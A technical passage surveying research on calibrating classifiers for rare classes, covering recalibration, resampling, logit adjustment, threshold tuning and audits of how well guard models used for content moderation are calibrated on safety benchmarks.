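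Pooling all classes works well for a different goal, calibrating only the confidence that the top prediction is right. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) tests a method much like the reduced correction on far more models. For ResNet networks on ImageNet, the ECE was 7.5% after one-vs-rest histogram binning and 0.55% after the pooled version. For RoBERTa, a language model, on a ten-topic text dataset, the figures were 3.4% and 0.58%.

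According to the paper, this approach is unlikely to improve class-wise calibration. Benign traffic would also be a problem on a moderation filter. If 99.9% of prompts are benign and the filter nearly always predicts "benign", its top prediction is almost always right, and the correction would mostly reflect those correct "benign" predictions.

Berta and colleagues find that the number of classes also affects which correction works best. On tabular datasets with three classes, their best one-vs-rest correction beat their best multiclass correction more often than not. This advantage faded as they added datasets with four to six classes, and one-vs-rest methods did much worse than multiclass methods on image datasets, some of which have 100 classes or more. Moderation services typically have about a dozen categories, but the comparison covers only single-label classifiers, so it provides little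 evidence about services that score each category independently.

Birdsong recordings are a closer parallel, because several species can sing at once and some are very rare. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues, 2025) tests four classifiers that give each species its own yes-or-no score. Two were mostly overconfident and two underconfident, and calibration varied considerably across recording sites and species. Platt scaling with ten minutes of labelled sound from the test data improved calibration significantly, while corrections shared across all sites did less well. The classifiers process sound in five-second clips, so ten minutes is only 120 clips, and a rare species may not sing in any of them.

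Schwinger and colleagues were surprised that the rarer species seemed better calibrated than the common ones. The cause may be small samples, or it may be the measure, since scores near zero for a very rare class produce hardly any calibration error.

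## Experiments on resampling, prior correction and threshold tuning for rare classes

Instead of fitting a separate correction for a rare category, an operator can use a simpler method, such as tuning the category's threshold, giving the category more weight in training, or adjusting its scores with a formula based on its frequency. Recalibration greatly improves decisions at a fixed threshold if the scores are badly off there, but adds almost nothing once the operator has tuned the threshold. It is still useful when the operator reads scores as probabilities or compares them across categories.

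### Fixed and tuned thresholds

Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani (2022), in *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification*, trained neural networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and tuberculosis in chest X-rays. They varied the training sets to include from 20% to 100% as many diseased images as healthy ones, but their test sets always contained equal numbers of both. They tried Platt scaling, beta calibration and spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve, and kept whichever gave the lowest ECE.

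With the most imbalanced training data, recalibration improved the probabilities, reducing ECE from 0.21 to 0.03 on the retinas and from 0.32 to 0.08 on the X-rays. To see whether it also improved decisions, the researchers compared a threshold of 0.5 with the threshold that gave the highest F1. The table shows the results for the same training data. The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the correlation between predicted and true labels.

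| Images | Scores | Threshold | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | Raw | 0.5 | 74.2% | 0.557 |
| Retinas | Recalibrated | 0.5 | 81.2% | 0.631 |
| Retinas | Raw | 0.214 (tuned) | 81.3% | 0.631 |
| Retinas | Recalibrated | 0.470 (tuned) | 81.3% | 0.631 |
| X-rays | Raw | 0.5 | 50.0% | undefined |
| X-rays | Recalibrated | 0.5 | 60.5% | 0.214 |
| X-rays | Raw | 0.163 (tuned) | 63.5% | 0.306 |
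| X-rays | Recalibrated | 0.419 (tuned) | 64.0% | 0.319 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the raw X-ray model missed all 100 cases of tuberculosis, and recalibration improved MCC significantly on both kinds of image (p < 0.05). The gains were small for the two more balanced training mixes in the main results, and the paper does not mark them as significant. After threshold tuning, recalibration made no significant difference with any training mix (p > 0.05), and the remaining gap on the X-rays was one image in 200.

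For the retinal images, the correction was Platt scaling, which preserves the images' ranking, so the tuned thresholds of 0.214 and 0.470 gave the same results. The paper does not mention using separate images to fit the corrections or choose the thresholds, so all the figures may be somewhat too favourable.

Much of the gain at 0.5 probably came from the change in base rate. The models were trained on one diseased image for every five healthy ones, then tested on equal numbers of each. According to the base-rate formula of Saerens and colleagues, a raw score of 0.167 should correspond to a probability of 0.5 after that change, and the tuned raw thresholds were close to 0.167. In moderation, the base rate usually falls after training, rather than rising as it did here, and operators have far fewer positives for tuning than the 100 or 300 in these test sets.

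### How resampling changes probabilities

Developers often respond to a rare class by changing the training data. Undersampling discards items from the common class, and oversampling repeats items from the rare one. SMOTE creates artificial rare items by interpolating between similar real ones. Class weighting leaves the data unchanged but makes mistakes on the rare class count for more.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared these methods on five tabular datasets in which the rarer class made up 1.4% to 35% of the items. The table shows results averaged over two kinds of model built from decision trees and ten repetitions. AUC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative.

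| Training and correction | ECE | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| Class weighting | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.511 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 | 0.508 |

Undersampling produced the worst probabilities and the highest F1, so a developer who chose a method by F1 alone would pick the one whose scores are least suitable for a cost-based threshold. Class weighting and SMOTE harmed the probabilities much less.

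A single Platt step after SMOTE reduced ECE by about two thirds, but it also lowered F1. Training on balanced data had probably pushed the scores of more rare items above 0.5, and recalibration brought many of them back below it. The lower F1 matters mainly to an operator that keeps a threshold of 0.5.

Recalibration also worsened ranking, lowering the SMOTE model's AUC by 0.019. Liu reports a loss of 0.002, but that figure compares the recalibrated SMOTE model with the model trained without any adjustment. Fitting the correction took 30% of the training data, which left fewer examples for training the classifier. This matters more for a rare harm category, which has few examples to begin with.

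The experiment recalibrated only the SMOTE models. It therefore doesn't show whether Platt scaling would have corrected the calibration of the undersampled models, or whether SMOTE followed by Platt scaling is any better than Platt scaling on an ordinary model.

The rarest class had 34 positives among 2,417 items. Undersampling raised its ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the size of the training set, about 50 items, because a control model trained on equally few items had nearly the same error. But the control's training set was also half positive, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the small sample from that of the changed base rate.

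Recalibrating the SMOTE model lowered its ECE on this dataset to 0.004 with Platt scaling and 0.006 with isotonic regression. These low values are weak evidence that the corrections can be trusted, because each correction relied on about eight positives and a classifier that always output zero would have an ECE of only 0.014.

Liu also tried the base-rate formula on the SMOTE models, since it needs no held-out data. For gradient boosting, the formula raised ECE from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026. Liu argues that SMOTE violates the formula's assumption by changing what the rare items look like as well as how many there are. Alternatively, the models' predictions may not have fully shifted to the artificial base rate, in which case subtracting the full theoretical shift would overcorrect. SMOTE raised average ECE by only 0.009, a small change for models trained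 on equal numbers of both classes.

### When weights disturb comparisons between categories

Akifumi Goto measured how much of such a shift models actually adopt. Goto (2026), in *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, studies systems that train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label and give every label its own weight. If positives for label $j$ count $w_j$ times as much as negatives, an ideal classifier's score $q_j$ is related to the true probability $p_j$ by

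$$\ln\frac{q_j}{1-q_j}=\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}+\ln w_j.$$

Developers commonly set $w_j$ to the number of negatives divided by the number of positives. For a threat category with a base rate of 0.017%, the weight is about 5,900 and adds 8.7 to the logit. For a harassment category with a base rate of 1%, the weight is 99 and adds 4.6. A prompt with a 1% chance of being a threat and a 20% chance of being harassment would then score 0.98 for threats and 0.96 for harassment. The weights don't change the ranking within each category, so an operator could still find a suitable threshold. But the prompt scores higher for threats even though it is 20 times as likely to be harassment.

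Goto's main experiments used data on 24 products from the bank Santander and the 4,000 most common products from the grocery service Instacart. Gradient-boosted models ranked the products each customer was likely to choose next. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the products a customer chose appear near the top of a list of seven.

| Scores used for ranking | Santander | Instacart |
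|---|---|---|
| Trained without weights | 0.808 | 0.131 |
| Trained without weights, separate isotonic corrections | 0.819 | 0.250 |
| Trained with weights | 0.117 | 0.001 |
| Trained with weights, $\ln w_j$ subtracted | 0.151 | 0.017 |
| Trained with weights, one shared isotonic correction | 0.261 | 0.004 |
| Trained with weights, separate isotonic corrections | 0.784 | 0.225 |
| Same list for everyone, by popularity | 0.535 | 0.056 |

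The weights made both rankings much worse, and subtracting the theoretical shift barely helped. When Goto added $\ln w_j$ to the logits of the unweighted Santander model, its score fell only to 0.646, so the theoretical shift accounts for 23% of the drop in score caused by the weights. Goto calls the gap between the intended and the actual shift "slippage".

One of the two causes of slippage is tied scores. In the weighted Santander model, 16.6% of the stored scores were exactly 1.0, and no later correction of a product's scores can recover the order of those ties. A moderation threshold would have the same problem, because an operator could only block all the tied prompts or none of them. Storing the logits instead of the rounded scores would preserve the order within each category.

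The other cause is a limit on how far the model can shift. Some developers cap each tree's step. With $T$ trees, a learning rate of $\eta$ and a cap of $c$, the average shift for a label cannot exceed $T\eta c$. For 60 trees, a learning rate of 0.05 and a cap of 1, the limit is 3. If the weight implies a shift of 8.7, subtracting that amount overshoots by at least 5.7. With a cap of 5, the Santander model came closer to the intended shift and had no scores at exactly 1.0. Subtraction then raised its ranking score from 0.718 to 0.806.

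Fitting a separate isotonic correction for each product doesn't require knowing the shift. Each correction maps a score to how often customers chose the product at that score, which puts all the products on the same scale. A shared correction cannot do this because it converts a given raw score to the same value for every product.

The unweighted models are the better test of what per-class recalibration adds. On Santander the ranking score rose slightly, from 0.808 to 0.819. On Instacart it nearly doubled, because the raw scores of 4,000 products were not comparable. The typical Instacart product had 37 positives to fit its correction. This is good evidence for correcting each category separately when an operator has to compare categories, for example to order a review queue. But Goto measured rankings within each customer's list and did not test thresholds or the accuracy of the probabilities.

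Three Santander products had no positives in the calibration data. With raw scores for these products and corrected scores for all the others, the weighted model reached only 0.465. The raw scores were far higher than the corrected ones, so products that nobody chose could rank above the others. Goto replaces every score for such a product with its base rate in the training data, which gives the 0.784 in the table.

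In moderation, this remedy would give every prompt the same score for the rarest category, so the filter could no longer single out any prompt for it. Goto acknowledges that a label with no calibration positives goes to the bottom of every list even if positives appear later. No such positives appeared in the Santander test data, so this did not visibly hurt the results.

Having a few positives was not always enough either. In a collection of 11 smaller datasets, separate isotonic corrections lowered the unweighted model's ranking score from 0.593 to 0.549 for bird sounds, where labels had a median of five calibration positives, and from 0.683 to 0.651 for medical texts, where the median was one. Two other datasets, with medians of five and six, gained from separate corrections, so Goto could not recommend a minimum number of positives. Using cross-validation to choose between separate corrections,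 a shared correction and no correction worked better. This approach fell more than 0.01 below the raw scores in 6 of 110 cases, compared with 29 when Goto always used separate corrections.

### From prior correction to logit adjustment

The base-rate formula can be too strong even when developers haven't reweighted the training data, because real models only approximate the true probabilities. Tian, Glaser and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior Re-calibration for Imbalanced Datasets*, therefore added an adjustable exponent:

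$$p'_k=\frac{p_k\,(\pi'_k/\pi_k)^{\lambda}}{\sum_j p_j\,(\pi'_j/\pi_j)^{\lambda}}.$$

As before, $\pi_k$ is the old base rate of class $k$ and $\pi'_k$ is the new one. Setting $\lambda=0$ leaves the scores unchanged, and $\lambda=1$ gives the formula of Saerens and colleagues. For values in between, the paper derives scores by minimizing a weighted sum of the distances to those two sets of scores.

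For a rare category, the exponent can change whether the operator blocks a prompt. In the earlier example with a base rate of 0.017%, the full correction turned a test-set score of 0.9 into 0.0015, while $\lambda=0.5$ gives 0.105. With a blocking threshold of 0.01, the operator would allow the prompt under the full correction but block it under $\lambda=0.5$.

Tian and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to maximize performance on validation data. On the iNaturalist photographs, which cover 8,142 classes, the correction reduced one network's error rate from 38.0% to 32.2%. They also tested the correction on labelling every pixel in street scenes. Weighting rare classes more heavily in training raised average accuracy per class from 88.6% to 97.9%, but caused many false detections, and average overlap with the true regions fell from 84.5% to 76.9%. The correction with $\lambda=0.2$ raised accuracy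 to 94.9% and left overlap almost unchanged at 84.7%.

These results concern decisions, despite "re-calibration" in the paper's title. The paper reports accuracy and overlap, and a $\lambda$ that maximizes these metrics need not produce calibrated probabilities.

Later researchers use much the same correction under the name "logit adjustment". They subtract $\tau\ln\pi_k$ from each class's logit, which equals Tian's formula when all the new base rates are the same and $\tau=\lambda$. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logit Adjustment*, modified this correction by estimating a separate offset for each class from held-out data, so that it could reflect errors unrelated to frequency. They also shrank the offsets of rare classes towards the average for classes of similar frequency.

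The learned offsets were only slightly better than the formula. On four of five datasets, they changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.8 percentage points. On the fifth, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 66.2%, but this result is based on only 32 cases. All the figures cover only items whose true class was among the model's top ten. Most of the gain available from a fixed correction therefore came from knowing the class frequencies, although the formula also needed held-out data to choose $\tau$.

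On a version of ImageNet with classes of unequal size, the learned offsets raised accuracy on rare classes from 47.4% to 59.9% but lowered it on frequent ones from 76.7% to 67.8%.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no fixed offset can correct certain mistakes without causing others. In their example, a classifier gives a photograph of a leopard a score of 30% for "leopard" and 70% for "cat", and gives a photograph of a cat 33% for "leopard" and 67% for "cat". The leopard offset would have to exceed $\ln(70/30)=0.85$ to correct the first photograph's label, but stay below $\ln(67/33)=0.71$ to keep the second one correct.

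The proposed solution adds a term that depends on the competing classes for each item. It improved accuracy over learned offsets by less than one percentage point on four datasets. On the 32 rare-disease cases, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 85.6%, a gain with a 95% interval of 6 to 31 points. For these cases, the added term also used medical data on how similar the diseases' symptoms are, which the original classifier did not have.

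### Tuning a threshold on a handful of positives

Threshold tuning removed the benefit of recalibration in the medical-image study, but that study had many positive examples. *On the Thresholding Strategy for Infrequent Labels in Multi-label Classification* (Lin and Lin, 2023) examines labels with fewer than ten. The standard method splits the data into parts, finds the threshold with the highest F1 on each part using a model trained on the others, and averages these thresholds.

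The trouble comes from the definition of F1. With $TP$ hits, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses,

$$F1=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}.$$

A threshold that catches no positives has an F1 of zero, however few false alarms it produces, so any threshold that catches even one positive has a higher F1. In an example from a set of Wikipedia articles, one validation part contained two positives, both with low scores. The threshold with the best F1 caught one of them along with 1,419 false alarms. Its F1 was only 0.0014, but every stricter threshold had an F1 of zero.

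Lin and Lin add constants to the formula:

$$F1_{a,b}=\frac{a+2TP}{b+2TP+FP+FN}.$$

With $a=b=1$, flagging nothing in the example gives 1/3, and the very low threshold gives 3/1,423, or 0.002. The smoothed measure therefore prefers to flag nothing. They prove that the number of false alarms at the best threshold is at most

$$TP\left(\frac{2(b+P)}{a}-1\right),$$

where $P$ is the number of positives in the validation data. In the example, this allows five false alarms per hit.

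The selected threshold is then just above the score of the highest-scoring negative in the validation data. This is often still lower than the default threshold, because classifiers trained on very few positives tend to give low scores even to actual positives. Smoothing can therefore catch more positives than the default without causing many false alarms.

The table shows results on two text collections, in which 64% and 89% of the labels had fewer than ten positives. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of all labels, so each rare label counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 pools the hits and errors of all labels before computing F1, so many false alarms on rare labels can lower it sharply. All figures are percentages.

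| Threshold method | EU laws: micro-F1 | EU laws: macro-F1 | Wikipedia: micro-F1 | Wikipedia: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 52.6 | 17.4 | 26.2 | 2.1 |
| Tuned separately on F1 | 21.8 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| Smoothed, same $a$ and $b$ for all labels | 56.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| Smoothed, separate $a$ and $b$ for each label | 38.6 | 28.1 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Ordinary tuning improved macro-F1 but sharply reduced micro-F1. Smoothing improved both, but only when Lin and Lin chose the constants for all labels together. Choosing them separately for each label reintroduced much of the overfitting, because each choice again depended on an F1 calculated from a few positives.

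For labels with five or fewer positives, smoothing did about as well as an older rule that resets the threshold to the highest validation score whenever tuning yields a low F1. Smoothing usually helped most on labels with roughly 10 to 100 positives. It therefore prevents absurd thresholds on the rarest labels, but it can't make up for having too few positives to show how they score.

These results concern decisions only. The classifiers were support vector machines, and the study did not convert their scores into probabilities.

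An operator who minimizes total cost avoids this failure, because every false alarm counts even when the filter catches nothing. If a miss has 99 times the cost of a false alarm, flagging nothing in the Wikipedia example has a total cost of 198, compared with 1,518 for the very low threshold. A threshold that caught one positive with 50 false alarms would have a total cost of only 149, but smoothed F1 with $a=b=1$ would reject it. Smoothing F1 can thus produce a threshold that is too strict for a serious harm. Minimizing cost on two positives is still unreliable, since the best threshold depends heavily on which two are in the sample.

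### One shift per class

An operator that cannot change its thresholds can instead shift each category's scores. Munim, Saiem and colleagues (2026) tested such shifts in *A Free Knob*, mainly to see how far recalibration alone could change comparisons between weather forecasts. They measured success as hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, and calibration as the number of predicted events divided by the number that occurred. This calibration measure is weaker than matching probabilities to frequencies, because a system can predict the right number of events in entirely the wrong places.

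Munim and colleagues recalibrated a storm forecasting model that, at a fixed threshold for very intense storms, predicted only 17% as many events as occurred. This raised its success score from 0.147 to 0.264 without retraining. Before recalibration, a more elaborate model scored 0.307 and appeared more than twice as good. After they recalibrated both, the elaborate model's lead was only 13%.

They also applied one logit shift per class to a model that labels the pixels of photographs. They fitted the shifts on half of the images, aiming for the right number of predicted pixels in each class at a threshold of 0.5, and tested them on the other half. They left out classes with too little calibration data, because a shift for those would mostly fit noise, so the published results don't show how the method performs on such classes.

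Across the 20 reported classes, the average success score fell by 0.002. The score rose by 0.027 for boats and fell by 0.035 for dining tables. The shifts tended to help classes that the model had predicted too rarely, but 11 of the 20 already had nearly the right number of predicted pixels and so had little to gain. Munim and colleagues conclude that recalibration changes results substantially only when the threshold is fixed in advance and the scores are badly calibrated at that threshold.

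Even a small correction could lower the success score. The model's count of television pixels was 96% of the true count, yet the shift lowered the score for televisions by 0.025. The researchers suggest that noise in the calibration half may have produced the wrong shift for the test half. Choosing the shift by the success score itself reduced the drop to 0.010. Televisions made up 0.4% of the pixels, about 24 times the share of threatening hate in OpenAI's sample of user prompts.

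## Benchmark audits of guard-model calibration

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers or models for tabular data. Since 2024, researchers have also measured the calibration of guard models on public benchmarks of harmful and harmless text and found most of them overconfident. Fitting a single temperature reduces the calibration error a lot if the fitting data resembles the test data, but hardly at all if it comes from a different benchmark. No published study appears to have recalibrated a guard model separately for each category of harm and tested it at natural base rates, so there is still no direct evidence that the gains from per-class recalibration carry over to moderation.

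### The first broad audit

Liu and colleagues carried out the first broad audit of guard-model calibration, testing nine models on 12 public benchmarks. Six of the models can judge users' prompts, and all nine can judge a chatbot's responses. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). Liu and colleagues regard any ECE above 10% as poor.

The researchers scored only each guard model's safe-or-unsafe verdict, because the models and benchmarks divide harm into different categories. They left out ShieldGemma because it checks one policy at a time and its policies don't match the benchmarks' labels.

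The same guard could be well calibrated on one benchmark and very badly calibrated on another. Meta's original Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.090 on a set of prompts released by OpenAI and 0.681 on HarmBench, a set of 239 harmful requests. Its calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the response. On responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, its ECE was 0.105 for Llama 2 and 0.494 for Solar, though these figures come from only 69 and 45 answers. An accurate guard could also be poorly calibrated. WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts, but its ECE was 0.349.

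Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Llama Guard's mistakes were mostly misses. On prompts from the WildGuardMix benchmark, it flagged 2.4% of the benign ones and missed 60.9% of the harmful ones. Temperature scaling could not correct these misses at a threshold of 0.5.

### A temperature from one benchmark

Liu and colleagues used XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, to fit one temperature for each guard model. They then applied these temperatures to every benchmark.

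Averaged over the six guards that judge prompts, ECE fell from 0.16 to 0.11 on XSTest itself but stayed at 0.22 on the other six prompt benchmarks. The temperatures helped slightly on the four response benchmarks, where average ECE over nine guards fell from 0.21 to 0.20. On those benchmarks, the ECE of MD-Judge, which was not overconfident to begin with, rose from 0.114 to 0.145.

### Contextual and batch calibration

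The audit also tested two corrections that need no labelled data. Contextual calibration measures a guard's built-in leaning by giving it an input with no content, in this case a single space. If the guard gives the blank input an unsafe score of $q$, the correction changes every other unsafe score $p$ to

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

This is a Platt correction with a slope of 1 and a shift computed from the blank input instead of labels. Batch calibration uses the same formula, but $q$ is the guard's average unsafe score over a batch of unlabelled items. Liu and colleagues used each whole test set as the batch.

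The table averages ECE over benchmarks and then over guards.

| Correction | Prompts (six guards) | Responses (nine guards) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| Temperature from XSTest | 0.205 | 0.198 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.215 | 0.264 |
| Batch calibration | 0.257 | 0.214 |

Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts because it lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards. The exception was WildGuard, whose ECE rose from 0.144 to 0.241, enough to outweigh the other gains. WildGuard's results also show that both corrections depend heavily on how many of the test prompts are harmful:

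| Benchmark | Share harmful | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, contextual | ECE, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13% | 0.198 | 0.390 | 0.238 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 0.338 | 0.587 | 0.336 |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 0.197 | 0.186 | 0.195 |
| XSTest | 44% | 0.050 | 0.255 | 0.038 |
| Aegis | 65% | 0.120 | 0.265 | 0.127 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 0.044 | 0.002 | 0.252 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.306 |

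WildGuard gives a blank prompt an unsafe score of 0.005, so contextual calibration multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199. A raw score of 0.01 becomes 0.67. The adjusted scores look almost perfectly calibrated on the two benchmarks with only harmful prompts, because a guard that called every prompt unsafe with complete certainty would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero there. On ToxicChat, which consists of real prompts from a public chatbot demo, contextual calibration doubled the ECE.

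Batch calibration moves a prompt with the batch's average score to 0.5, which makes sense only if about half of the batch is harmful. When every prompt is harmful, it lowers scores that were rightly high, and for a rare category it would raise scores that are rightly low. If the scores for a category with a base rate of 0.017% were already calibrated, their average would be 0.00017. Batch calibration would multiply the odds by nearly 5,900, so every prompt with an average or higher score would reach at least 0.5. Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in the share of harmful prompts explain the method's poor results.

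### Fitting and testing on the same pool

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a later benchmark, shows much larger gains. It combines about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. Six general-purpose language models had to flag each item or let it pass. Hu fitted one temperature per model on a random half of the pooled items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

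| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 3.2 times |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 6.0 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 4.1 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 5.0 times |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 3.5 times |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 2.8 times |

Hu's audit differs from the earlier one mainly in the data used to fit the temperature. Hu fitted it on one half of the data and tested it on the other, with the same mix of seven benchmarks in each half. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on XSTest and applied it to benchmarks with other kinds of prompts and different proportions of harmful content. Hu's result therefore shows how well a single temperature can work when the calibration data match the traffic. Fitting the temperature on six benchmarks and testing it on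 the seventh would have been informative, but Hu left out benchmarks only to check the rankings of models.

Another test by Liu and colleagues suggests that this explains only part of the gap. They fitted temperatures for three versions of Llama Guard on 100 items from WildGuardMix's training data and tested them on its test data. ECE fell by 18% to 30%. Temperatures from XSTest had lowered it by at most 9% and sometimes raised it.

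The type of model may account for some of the rest. Hu's figures are for general-purpose models. The study also tested four dedicated guards but does not report temperature scaling for them. In addition, Liu and colleagues tried temperatures only up to 5, while five of Hu's six models needed higher ones. That limit would have reduced the gain for any of Liu's guards that needed a higher temperature.

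Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, tested corrections on input formats that the guard had not seen in training. Guards usually learn from single prompts and responses, but operators now also use them to check the action logs of AI agents and compliance with custom policies. The small guard Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B had an ECE between 0.02 and 0.09 on ordinary prompts and responses, and between 0.40 and 0.49 on three benchmarks in the newer formats. Every open guard in the study had an ECE above 0.30 on at least one of these three benchmarks.

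Pham and colleagues retrained this guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats. Before any correction, the retrained guard's average ECE on the three benchmarks was 0.30. A temperature fitted on held-out rewritten cases lowered it to 0.18, and contextual calibration lowered it to 0.15. These gains are larger than those from XSTest but smaller than Hu's, as expected when the calibration data only partly resemble the test data.

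Changing the training worked even better. Average ECE was 0.08 when Pham and colleagues penalized overconfidence during training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to be consistent across different wordings lowered their ECE by 35% to 40% on one benchmark. *Safety Reconstructed* gives an average ECE of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Qwen3Guard and WildGuard classified well in the same tests, but Qwen3Guard in particular made many more mistakes than LLaDA-Guard with over 90% confidence.

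### What temperature scaling changed

Hu notes that temperature scaling changed no decisions. This is true at a threshold of 0.5, but scaling can change many decisions at any other threshold. With Llama-3.1-8B's temperature of 9, a raw score of 0.9999 becomes 0.74, so an operator with a threshold of 0.9 would stop blocking that item.

Llama-3.1-8B also shows that a model's ECE can improve without the model becoming more useful. It classified only 53.6% of the items correctly, little better than chance, and flagged 85% of the benign ones. The high temperature lowered its ECE by bringing its confidence closer to this low accuracy, but at a threshold of 0.5 the corrected model still flagged the same share of benign items.

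Temperature scaling also left the order of the scores unchanged, so it could not help an operator decide which items to send to human reviewers. Sending reviewers the half of the items with the lowest confidence reduced the error rate on the remaining items from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B. Hu also asked the models to rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. These ratings had a lower ECE than the token probabilities for all six models, but were less useful for identifying mistakes.

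A temperature fitted under one set of instructions may not even work under another. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" and retested four models on three of the benchmarks. On one benchmark of moral judgements, OLMo-2-7B flagged 3% of the benign items and missed 80% of the harmful ones before the swap. Afterwards, it flagged 73% and missed 2%. The swap had clearly shifted the model's logits, and a temperature can't correct a shift because it only scales them.

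### Calibration error by true label

A single ECE figure also doesn't show which items the errors come from. Hu therefore computed ECE separately for truly harmful and truly benign items.

| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE on benign items | ECE on harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.730 | 0.030 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.322 | 0.085 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.264 | 0.073 |
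| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.172 | 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.139 | 0.250 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.063 | 0.310 |

Llama-3.1-8B looks well calibrated on harmful items, with an ECE of 0.030, but very poorly calibrated on benign ones, with an ECE of 0.730. Its overall ECE of 0.368 is not representative of either group. OLMo-2-7B shows the opposite pattern, with good calibration on benign items and poor calibration on harmful ones.

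Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show calibration errors in a table like this. Suppose ten items score 0.8 and eight of them are harmful. The classifier labels all ten harmful with a confidence of 0.8. It is right about all eight harmful items, a gap of 0.2 for that group, and wrong about both benign ones, a gap of 0.8. Hu's split is therefore a better guide to the direction of a model's mistakes than to how far its scores need correcting.

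An ECE measured on balanced data doesn't apply to live traffic. Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B have nearly the same overall ECE on the benchmark, 0.126 and 0.127. But if 99.9% of items were benign and resembled the benchmark's benign items, ECE would be about 0.17 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.06 for OLMo-2-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it would double to 0.73.

A temperature fitted on balanced data has the same weakness, because adjusting scores to a much lower base rate requires a large shift in the logit, and a temperature can only scale it.

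### Base rates and the choice of model

The base rate also affects which model an operator should choose. Hu compares models by their expected cost per item,

$$R=(1-\pi)\,\text{FA}+\pi\lambda\,\text{Miss},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of content that is harmful, FA is the false-positive rate, Miss is the share of harmful items that the model lets through, and $\lambda$ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Hu finds that Qwen2.5-32B is cheapest when the two mistakes have equal weight, that OLMo-2-7B is cheapest when at most 5% of content is harmful, and that a heavier penalty for misses favours models that miss less.

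Hu compares models only with one another. The table applies the formula to two of them, to Llama Guard 3 and to an operator that blocks nothing. The rates for Llama Guard 3 exclude the moral-judgement benchmark, which Hu considered outside the guards' task.

| Share harmful | Cost of a miss | Qwen2.5-32B | OLMo-2-7B | Llama Guard 3 | Block nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.137 | 0.320 | 0.197 | 0.500 |
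| 5% | 1 | 0.181 | 0.120 | 0.063 | 0.050 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.220 | 0.364 | 0.218 | 0.500 |
| 0.017% | 99 | 0.187 | 0.107 | 0.054 | 0.017 |

OLMo-2-7B beats Qwen2.5-32B when harmful content is rare and misses do little damage, but only because it flags less content. At these error rates, whenever OLMo-2-7B has a lower expected loss than Qwen2.5-32B, blocking nothing has a lower expected loss than either. For a category with a base rate of 0.017%, even Llama Guard 3 would be worth using only if a miss were more than 430 times as bad as a false alarm.

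These figures are probably too pessimistic for live traffic. Some of the benchmarks include benign items selected because they look harmful, and most real prompts are easier. The models also classified items at the equivalent of a 0.5 threshold, and a higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms. Even so, the table shows that an operator cannot choose a guard model for a rare category based on its accuracy on balanced data.

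### Scores at zero and one

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which can leave the operator with almost no scores between 0 and 1. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that one such guard, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which judges text and images, gave 99.8% of items a score of 0 or 1. The written reasoning usually settles the answer before the guard gives its verdict, so the verdict token gets nearly all of the probability.

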